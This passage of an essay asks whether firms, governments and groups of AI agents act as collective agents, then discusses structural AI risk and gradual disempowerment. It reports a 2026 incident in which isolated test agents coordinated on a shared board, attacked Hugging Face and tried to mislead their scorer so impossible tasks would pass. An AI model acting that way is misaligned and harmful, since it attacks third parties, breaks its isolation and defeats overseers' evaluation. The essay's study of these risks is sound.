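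Whether this counts against profit-seeking depends on the cost of bidding well. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008), an earlier study of the same market, found that large firms bid close to the profit-maximizing benchmark and small ones did not. It argued that the fixed cost of a skilled trading desk could make the small firms' behaviour reasonable. The 2019 paper estimates that bidding well, compared with staying out, would gain each firm between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year, and concludes that this is enough to pay for a desk. That range is a rough extrapolation from early-evening auctions to every hour of the year. The earlier paper also estimated that small firms improved by 10 per cent a year, while the later one found no substantial learning.

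The later paper explains the differences between firms with a "cognitive hierarchy". Firms at the lowest level bid without considering their rivals, firms at the next level assume that all their rivals are at the lowest, and so on. The paper placed larger firms at higher levels, and managers' academic training had a smaller effect than size did. Ariel Pakes (2017), an economist who discussed a draft of the paper, noted that it had to rely on detailed assumptions that nobody had tested before.

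Under the causal test of agency, an agent changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant provided a natural version of this test by making firms' sales less sensitive to their own prices. Firms that the model placed high in the hierarchy adjusted their bids accordingly, but firms that it placed low did not. By that test, some firms in the market bid like agents and others more like devices.

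### A poor maximizer or a different goal?

A firm that misses profit may be bad at pursuing it, or it may be pursuing something else. In the simplified auction, two quite different firms would both ask $38:

- **A mistaken profit-seeker** thinks that each extra dollar loses it only about 1.1 megawatt-hours of sales, when it really loses 10. On that belief $38 is the best price, and the firm's sales at $38 never contradict it.
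- **A firm that dislikes running its plant** knows the demand exactly but counts each megawatt-hour as costing an extra $16 in wear and trouble. For this firm, $38 really is the best price.

Records of past bids can't distinguish a firm that is mistaken about demand from one that bids the same way for another reason. A researcher could tell them apart by showing both firms the true demand. The mistaken firm would cut its price to $30, and the other would change nothing. Some of the Texas sellers were municipal utilities, such as the City of Bryan, which may care more about reliable power for residents than about trading profits.

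A trial in India came close to this experiment. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policies, researchers randomly chose which of 17 large textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants among them, would receive free management consulting. The plants were so disorganised that checking and mending cloth took up an average of 19 per cent of their manpower.

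J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that after four months of intensive consulting, quality defects had fallen by about half and output had risen by 9.4 per cent. Productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within the first year, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 a year for each treated plant. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, concluded that firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. That fits firms that seek profit but are mistaken about how to get it better than firms with another goal, since owners who did not care about profit would have had little reason to act on the advice. But the sample was small, and the consultants also did work that the owners might not have wanted to pay for or do themselves.

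Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the trial. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Changes of manager were among the reasons firms gave most often. Some of the firms' competence therefore left with particular people, while the rest had become part of how the plants ran. Knowing whether a firm's aims outlast its managers would tell us more about agency, since a plant can lose a good way of tracking stock and still pursue profit.

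### Firms that settle for good enough

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things, and argued that it has no single goal to maximize. The coalition sets targets for things such as sales, stock, production and profit. It settles for results that meet those targets and looks for better methods mainly when it misses one. Targets rise after good years and fall after bad ones.

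The coalition also avoids many of its conflicts by attending to its goals one at a time. Suppose the bakery chain's shops run out of bread by noon, so the sales manager gets extra ovens. Six months later the accountant complains about unsold loaves, and the chain shuts some ovens down. An observer who expects one utility function will see the firm reverse its preference about ovens. On Cyert and March's account, the firm has two targets and has shifted its attention from one to the other. In the grid experiments on agents and devices, a system could likewise change its goal and still count as an agent, but only if it did so rarely.

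Cyert and March tested part of their theory on a department store. Their model of how buyers priced ordinary goods divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. For an item that cost $6.50, this gives $10.83, which rounds to $10.95. The model predicted about 95 per cent of a sample of nearly 200 prices to the penny. The rule doesn't include profit or demand, so for this decision the store is easier to describe as a device than as an agent. But someone chose 0.6, perhaps because other numbers had earned less, and the rule doesn't predict how the store would respond if its usual mark-up stopped being profitable.

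### Three accounts of one government

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and after nearly a week of secret debate President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three ways, first in a 1969 article and then in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*.

In one account of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was a single actor choosing the best means to its ends. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and risked war. It chose a blockade, which put pressure on the Soviet Union but left it room to back down.

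Allison's second account treats a government as a set of large organisations, each following its own routines. It explains details of the Cuban missile crisis that look odd if each side was a single careful planner. Soviet crews built the missile sites in the same layout they used at home and at first did not camouflage them, although their government wanted to keep the missiles secret. A US flight over western Cuba took place about ten days after officials decided on it, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed over who should fly. The Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, which made the blockade more attractive.

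In the last account, the government's decision came out of bargaining between people with different jobs, information and influence. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the president's brother Robert argued for a blockade. On this view, the decision could have been different with other people in the room.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that a president chooses many of the people who bargain and can overrule them, so the bargaining partly reflects his own goals. Allison also fitted all three accounts to events whose outcome he knew, so the crisis can't show which would have predicted best beforehand. Even so, the single-actor account explains the choice of a blockade fairly well, and the account based on routines explains how each side carried out its plans. A crisis in which the president spends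 days on one question is also the most favourable case for treating a government as one agent, because few decisions about licences or roads get that kind of attention.

### A charity that achieved its aim

Sociologists call it "goal displacement" when an organisation's means gradually replace its original end, as when officials apply a rule for its own sake. An organisation can also take up a new goal after achieving its original one. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its local volunteers raised money through the March of Dimes campaign, and it paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. Trials showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects, and it later renamed itself the March of Dimes.

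If the foundation's goal was to defeat polio, it should have closed once the vaccine succeeded. If its goal was to survive, it should have looked for another cause, as it did. But a goal of improving children's health would also explain its behaviour before and after 1955, and so would staff and volunteers wanting to keep using their skills. The foundation did outlast the aim in its charter, so an observer can't simply infer an organisation's goal from its founding documents. The case is weak evidence of how often this happens, because charities that close after succeeding are easier to forget.

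### Does competition make firms act like maximizers?

Some economists have argued that firms can be treated as profit maximizers even if nobody inside them maximizes anything. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an economist could predict this without supposing that they had planned their route. Milton Friedman similarly argued in 1953 that firms whose behaviour is far from profit-maximizing are unlikely to stay in business for long. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight.

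Alchian argued that survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits. A firm can make half the profit it could and survive for decades if its rivals do no better. In Texas, only one of the firms that Hortaçsu and colleagues analysed had been sold by 2005, four years after the market opened. In India, Bloom and colleagues concluded that competition had not forced out badly managed firms, apparently because limits on managers' time kept better firms from expanding to replace them.

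Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, raised a deeper objection, which is that firms copy themselves too poorly for selection to accumulate. He started from the Price equation, which in its simplest form gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation:

change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is the number of successors something leaves divided by the average number. Its covariance with a trait is large when both vary a lot and rise together. Suppose half of all firms keep careful accounts, and careful firms leave 1.2 successors each while careless ones leave 0.8. If careful firms score 1 and careless ones 0, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the careful share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If successors copy their parents and careful firms keep the same advantage, the share reaches 98 per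 cent after ten generations. If half of the successors instead become careful or careless at random, with equal odds, the share never passes about 59 per cent.

Yudkowsky argued that firms pass on their traits too unreliably for selection to shape them much. Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a new subsidiary. DNA, by contrast, makes about one copying error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread. He accepted that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but compared this to short-lived stars being rarer in the night sky, since a star that burns for longer does not make later stars do the same. He thought that people design the complicated features of firms and that bankruptcy adds only a few bits of selection.

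One reader of the post argued that business plans are what evolve, an idea from Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, and another doubted that people copy plans accurately enough. A third pointed out that firms copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing at all. The reply was that American manufacturers had been very slow to adopt statistical quality control, even after others had shown that it worked. Another reader observed that selection can matter without building anything complex, since a single round can make a rare type dominant if it was present at the start. This last point supports Friedman's argument, which needs only that competition removes the worst firms from a varied population.

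The Indian firms provide some direct evidence on copying. Bloom and colleagues found that, over nine years, few of the new practices spread between firms but many spread between plants of the same firm. Good practices could therefore multiply if well-run firms opened more plants, and the treated firms did so within three years. But the original plants had dropped about half of the practices the consultants taught them, so practices were poorly preserved even within a firm. A firm's purposeful behaviour seems to come more from the people who run it than from selection, unlike an ant colony's. This fits the view of a firm as a nexus of contracts better than it fits Friedman's comparison of firms to leaves.

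## Groups of AI agents in experiments and in one real incident

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents 200 times and change one sentence of its instructions, which nobody can do with a firm. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its own steps in carrying out a task. Calling these programs agents doesn't settle whether a group of them is a collective agent.

### Ten programs and a hidden number

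In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing game that earlier researchers had tried on people. In each round every agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

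Identical agents do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 304. If all ten guess 30, their total of 300 is too low. If they all move to 31, their total of 310 is too high, and they can swing between the two forever. To win, they have to behave differently, for example with six staying at 30 while four move to 31, although nobody tells them who should do what.

Riedl compared three prompts (the written instructions given to each agent), with 200 groups for each. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

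One of his measures asks whether the group's present state predicts its next state better than the separate guesses do. If I(a; b) is the number of bits that knowing a tells an observer about b, then:

joint structure = I(total now; next total) − sum of I(each agent's guess now; next total)

Suppose two agents guess odd or even numbers at random, and the next total is odd exactly when the current one is. The current total gives one bit about the next, and either guess alone gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the agents instead always make the same guess, and high and low totals alternate, the current total still gives one bit, but so does either guess alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

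Groups scored above zero with all three prompts, after correcting for chance and for trends over time. This is weaker evidence of teamwork than it may seem, because only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the usual 5 per cent significance test, no more than chance would give. The finding therefore depends on pooling many groups. Groups with the plain prompt also scored above zero, even though they never settled into a coordinated pattern.

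The prompts affected the other measures more. Riedl tested how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next total. The guesses had almost no predictive value with the first two prompts, but clearly had some when agents were told to think about one another. He also tested whether agents kept to different roles, such as regularly guessing above or below an equal share of the target. Personas made these differences more common, and telling agents to think about one another made them more common still.

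However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups did better when they had both complementary information, which the agents carry only jointly, and overlapping information, which keeps them working toward the same goal. Neither kind predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this result to argue that anyone who calls a team of agents more than the sum of its parts should measure both kinds.

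Stable roles show that a group is organised, but not that it has its own goal. Every agent in Riedl's game had the group's goal in its prompt. Riedl warns that such structure also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. He used only one game, and his weakest model, a small version of Llama, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. An experimenter could look for something closer to agency by removing one agent mid-game and seeing whether the others make up its share, as a colony replaces lost workers.

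### A market that chooses who acts

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used an auction to organise the agents in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents run the same language model, which the researchers never retrain. Each has its own prompt, a condition that decides when it may act, a fixed bid and a stock of money. At each step of a task, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the task gives at that step.

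Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier solve a maths problem that pays 10:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 7 from the verifier | +2 |
| Verifier | 7 to the executor | 10 as the reward | +3 |

The planner earns money although it never receives the reward directly, because it left the problem in a state that another agent would pay to take over. If its plan had been useless and no other agent had been eligible to continue, it would have lost 2. Credit for a good answer reaches earlier agents through these payments, without anyone judging each step.

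Agents also pay regular rent. The system deletes those that run out of money and replaces some with corrected versions, while rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A new agent always bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, so each one gets at least one trial.

The bids come to reflect what a turn is worth, although no agent works this out. If a turn earns 10 on average, an agent that bids 11 loses 1 per turn on average and eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 7 makes a profit, but a newcomer that does the job equally well can bid 7.1 and take its place. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best available agent, assuming that the same situation keeps recurring, average payoffs stay the same, and good newcomers keep arriving.

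The design comes from Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s, which modeled the mind as what Baum called a "laissez-faire economy of idiots". His agents were simple rules that made a fixed move when a condition held, and Qi and colleagues replaced the rules with language models. The backward payments come from earlier work by the computer scientist John Holland, who called the method a "bucket brigade" in 1985.

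Qi and colleagues report that their market matched or beat single agents with fuller access to the task in five areas, including maths, financial research and chip design. On maths, however, the claim depends on the best run. The market's best run scored 57.0 per cent against 51.9 for a single agent with no restrictions, but its average was 43.9. The results on financial questions are stronger, and they show which parts of the design mattered:

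| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without the auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without altered copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered performance by 4.5 points on average, and removing either method of producing new agents lowered it much more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selection among prompts, with the auction adding some.

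The designers supply the goal by deciding what earns a reward. If they rewarded wrong answers, the same auction would presumably enrich the agents that gave them. In the flour market, buyers and millers bring their own wants, and nobody can redirect the whole market by changing one number. The auction system is therefore more like a firm whose owners have written its charter than like an ordinary market.

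The market finds methods that nobody gave it. In the chip-design task, the designers rewarded only new records for energy use and speed, and the agents repeatedly arrived at a known efficient way of ordering the calculations. As with the licensing office, an external goal doesn't rule out agency. But Qi and colleagues froze the bids and switched off payments, births and bankruptcies before the final tests, so they tested a fixed ranking of agents that could no longer adapt to a change in the rewards. On the causal test of agency, the better candidate is the market during training, or the market together with its designers.

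### Agreement among copies

Members of a group can also reach the same answer by copying one another. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) cites two relevant studies from 2025. Choi and colleagues found that majorities and agents that seem more competent can systematically change a language-model agent's judgement. Ashery and colleagues found that a population of such agents can settle on shared conventions through local exchanges, without anyone imposing them.

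Agreement among AI agents can be unreliable even when they don't copy one another's answers. In the restaurant example, a majority vote of 101 people with independent tips was almost always right. If 101 copies of one model read the same review and draw the same conclusion, their majority is right only as often as a single copy, because they have no separate evidence to combine.

### The Hugging Face incident

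In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. It meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

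Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they wanted the automatic scoring program to pass them anyway. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work to see how they had reached an answer. Much of their joint effort, including the attack, went into finding out how the scorer worked or misleading it.

The agents divided the work among themselves. The one that opened the board later passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the second agent. But it did not run everything, and another agent became an important coordinator of the attack.

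The agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and "owner" to reserve shared resources or halt an action. These conventions helped them avoid interfering with one another, though conflicts still occurred. The agents also corrected some of their mistakes. When one agent's forecast of a wave of restarts in their working environments failed, others quickly rejected it. Nothing in Beebe's column of ants seems to have detected a failure in this way.

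A collective decision is harder to find. In the clearest candidate, one agent planned to email an outside researcher and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as improper, and the first seems to have dropped it. This resembles Wentworth's committee, in which any member can block a change, but it was one exchange between two agents.

The attack itself began without such a procedure. One agent posted a promising discovery, another confirmed it, and hundreds left other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during that period soon took part. This is closer to ants gathering on a strong trail than to a board of directors choosing between plans. Messages, like scent, stayed in the shared environment after the agents that left them had stopped running.

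Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. This might suggest that they had adopted the group's interests, and Wijk and colleagues found that many wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective". However, some of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent set up an experiment for the group, then removed it minutes before finishing because the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own task.

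### An institution, a crowd or one actor

Grinbaum quotes press reports that called the agents a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He thinks such phrases turn many small exchanges into one character with a plan, much as 200 fallen angels become a group by swearing a single oath in the ancient story of Mount Hermon. But he does not think reporters invented the group. He argues that the agents built a social order by using the message board, and that this order, which he calls "the Board", then constrained them.

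His best example is an agent that promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off. Its reasoning included "We should obey collective", and it appears to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Explaining this requires knowing what the agent had promised and what the others expected, as well as the task OpenAI gave it.

Grinbaum describes the Board as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its membership kept changing, it had no unified way of making decisions, and it could not be held responsible. He compares it to queues and markets, which also exist only through individuals but constrain them. Queues constrain their members without being agents, so his argument supports the view that the Board was a real social structure but leaves open whether it was a collective agent.

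In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026), who works at Microsoft, compares the agents to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication and gather on whatever channel is left. He sees them as a social network that developed its own norms and a temporary hierarchy. Because some agents refused to join or challenged the others, he thinks "a distribution of responses, rather than a single actor" describes them better.

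The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack fit Simon's reading. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents' separate goals explain why most of them joined, as drivers' separate goals explain a petrol queue.

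Similarly, attributing a false belief about the scorer to the group explains days of otherwise pointless work, whereas attributing a belief to an ant mill predicts nothing new. But each agent could hold this belief individually, since they had read the same paper about the test and then repeated its supposed implications to one another. The case for a group belief in List and Pettit's sense would be stronger if the group had acted on a judgement that most of its members rejected, as the employees did when they bought the safety device.

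### What one incident can establish

The incident shows that AI agents can divide labour, create conventions and continue work after the agents that started it have stopped, without anyone designing the group to do so. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether a different model would have done the same.

It also can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of shared training. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how much this explained their behaviour. Some agents independently reinvented the same way of addressing messages, and Simon notes that this could reflect similar instructions, training or surroundings. He also describes an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents made about 17,000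 edits to a dormant programming wiki, sharing answers and techniques. Both groups came from the same company, so he doesn't count one incident as an independent replication of the other.

The record contained far more text than Wijk and colleagues could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. The investigators warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents involved coordinated.

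*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on the incident's first step. Half of the agents had a task they could not finish, and one line in their settings listed a shared message board. Some of them started coordinating on the board, and the difference from a control condition was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed on a key. This may mean that agents look for one another because they are stuck, not because they already belong to a group. The experiment did not test whether a group, once formed, pursues a goal of its own.

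An experimenter could test whether a group has a goal beyond its members' goals, or a procedure for choosing leaders, by ending only the coordinators' runs. If it has either, other agents should take over the same projects. Something similar happened by accident. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But many other agents' runs had also ended, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

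## What the verdicts change in arguments about AI risk

Most warnings about groups of AI systems rest on the incentives of the members, which are the same whether or not the group is an agent with a goal of its own. The verdict on agency matters more for choosing a remedy and deciding who should be held responsible for the harm.

### Structural risk

People who study harm from AI often divide it into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this leaves out structural risk, which comes from incentives and relations between actors rather than from one actor's accident or malice. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely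 or not at all. On one reading, which historians dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Since one event can be both an accident and a result of incentives, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

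Suppose two AI companies share a market worth $10 million, and each can test its product or skip testing. Testing costs $1 million. If only one company skips it, that company releases earlier and takes $8 million of the market. Accidents cost each company $4 million if every product sold is untested, and proportionately less if only some are. The table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars.

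| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 4.0 | −2.2 |
| Company skips testing | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Each company earns more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and each earns 1.0 instead of 4.0. If a more cautious person takes over one company and insists on testing, untested products still make up 80 per cent of the market, and the cautious company loses money. A $4 million fine for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

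### What an agent adds

Neither company wants both to skip testing, and "the industry" doesn't want it either, because the two companies have no way of deciding anything together. A regulator therefore can't bargain with the industry as a whole. She can only change the rules or persuade the individual companies.

If a group is an agent, people dealing with it have more options. They can work out what it wants and predict what it will do in a new situation. They can bargain with it, as a government bargains with a firm whose board can sign a contract and honor it. They can also give it information, which is how consultants changed the Indian textile plants, and ask it to answer for what it did.

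She should also expect an agent to resist changes that threaten its goal. But resistance is a less reliable sign of agency than it seems, since the petrol market got round a price cap without having any goal. The evasion shrank when coupons made it less profitable for individual dealers. An agent that wanted the controls gone would have had a reason to try something else, such as lobbying or forging coupons, and to pay some of its members to do it.

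### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper about dividing Alice and Bob's cake, made an argument about AI that avoids the question of agency. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes social processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out their steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

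Critch's main example is an imagined "production web" of automated companies, which develops like this:

1. Researchers publish a method for combining language and planning, and technology firms use it to sell "management assistant" software.
2. Managers find that the software can run their staff. Companies that automate make deals faster and the others fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
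3. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another until, as a group, they need nothing from outside.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who receive generous payments to leave.
5. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have shown what the companies were doing.
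6. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
7. People eventually agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

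Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose business to countries with loose ones. In the fastest version, organisations run entirely by software bring about most of the same outcome in about a year. The outcome is the same in every version because competition to produce more keeps pushing in the same direction. He compares this pressure to a control loop, which keeps a system on course as a thermostat does.

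Critch chose not to call such processes agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. He offers an informal definition for readers who want to call them agents, under which a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across those of its members and it tends to keep going when someone interferes with one of them. Beebe's ant mill might qualify, which suggests how little the definition requires. Critch's argument works either way, since a loop of competitive pressure can exclude people from the economy even if it has no desires.

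The argument affects the choice of remedy. We could try to give every AI system a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, or we could reduce the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. He adds that some of these processes are useful, citing a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to control AI risks.

Experiments with AI agents give the general idea some support. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents that compete for scarce resources or meet repeatedly fall into failures known from human markets and organisations. Agents deliberating together also settled on answers through social influence, overriding better evidence from a minority. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that even perfectly aligned agents, meaning agents that do what their users want, can fail because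 of how they are organised. These are failures of small groups at set tasks, so they show that the mechanism exists but not that it could push a whole economy past the point of recovery.

### Could loyal companies compete just as well?

Commenters on Critch's post doubted that the production web could arise if each company's AI served its owners. A company with a loyal AI would also automate, trade quickly and produce as cheaply as possible. The AI's loyalty would affect only what the company did with the proceeds, which it could still pay to shareholders. If oxygen were running short, the company would put as much effort into securing oxygen as other companies put into building factories.

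Spending some of the proceeds on people slows a company's growth, but perhaps not by much. One commenter imagined an economy that reinvests 99 per cent of its income and an owner who reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller. The owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, which leaves 69 per cent of the original share.

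Another commenter argued that a handful of leading powers could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output, and they have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. In his view, the governments are few enough to reach an agreement and have as strong a motive to do so as they had to avoid nuclear war.

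Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. The checks are slow, so the board tells it to consult them less often, although the chief executive warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Small losses in alignment then build up, since 0.9999 looks close to perfect but is practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

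The first commenter answered that the story doesn't show that aligned systems would fail, because a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also asked where the goal of maximum production comes from if no company holds it for its own sake. Some of the systems might have come to value production in itself, which is ordinary misalignment. Or the web as a whole might have acquired a goal, but Critch doesn't claim this. The remaining possibility is that the companies all want something better and can't agree on it.

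Critch's case rests mainly on this failure to agree, so it requires the failure to last but doesn't require a collective agent. The argument that capable traders would sign contracts to capture any shared gain counts against him, because if the companies' AI systems can make binding promises, they have a reason to promise one another to slow down. Critch expected simple aims like production to win because they are easier to cooperate on than complicated human values. The commenter asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese rival, and lose sales by doing so, just because both valued output. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but loyal companies could make that kind of deal too.

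In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction in this way during the century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI power. These were personal estimates, and the discussion ended without agreement.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI system tried to seize power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. A government needs its citizens' taxes, labour and obedience, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.

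If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose that second source of influence, which also weakens the first. Suppose a state raises 80 per cent of its revenue from wages and 20 per cent from company profits. A general strike threatens most of its budget. If automation reverses the proportions, the same strike threatens only a fifth of it, and the state can more easily ignore the strikers. Companies that no longer need workers can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and the media, which makes it harder to vote for a change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become permanent even if each AI system is aligned with its operator.

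The objection about loyal companies applies here too. Shareholders with honest AI assistants could notice the trend and tell their assistants to resist it. People can also keep influence without doing useful work, as pensioners do in most democracies through their votes and savings. Some political scientists argue that oil revenue makes rulers less answerable because they need fewer taxes, which would support Kulveit and colleagues. But Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can, but won't necessarily, outlast a state's need for its citizens' taxes.

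The argument is also weaker for people who own a great deal. If a few thousand shareholders keep control of loyal AI systems, most people may lose their influence while humanity as a whole keeps its own. That would still be a disaster for most people, but the problem would be an extreme concentration of power, whose remedies include redistributing shares.

When Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy as misaligned, one can read this as saying only that its results no longer match what people want. On this reading, their argument does not require economies, states or cultures to be agents. If a state is an agent, the outlook is somewhat worse, because it might act to stop its citizens from regaining influence.

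### Are corporations and markets already superintelligent?

Some people are reassured that we already live with superintelligent systems. One forum post lists four worrying features of advanced AI and finds them all in markets. Markets produce far more than unorganised individuals could, and their output grows exponentially. They are hard to align with human interests, as pollution and monopolies show, and nobody understands in detail how they work, since no single person knows how to make a pencil from raw materials. On this argument, people have lived with markets for centuries, so these four features can't be enough to make something a threat to human survival.

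That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow that people would also survive superintelligent AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for superintelligence that no existing corporation meets. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Such a group of experts is roughly equivalent to a large corporation.

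One reason for setting the bar there is that a group's ability is not the sum of its members' abilities. A commenter on the forum argument imagined a market among 15 housecats. By his rough figures, they have about as many connections between brain cells as one human, but no system of trade would let them learn abstract mathematics. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in one game, in which they voted on their moves over the internet. The game was close, though, and voting is only one way to combine players' ideas.

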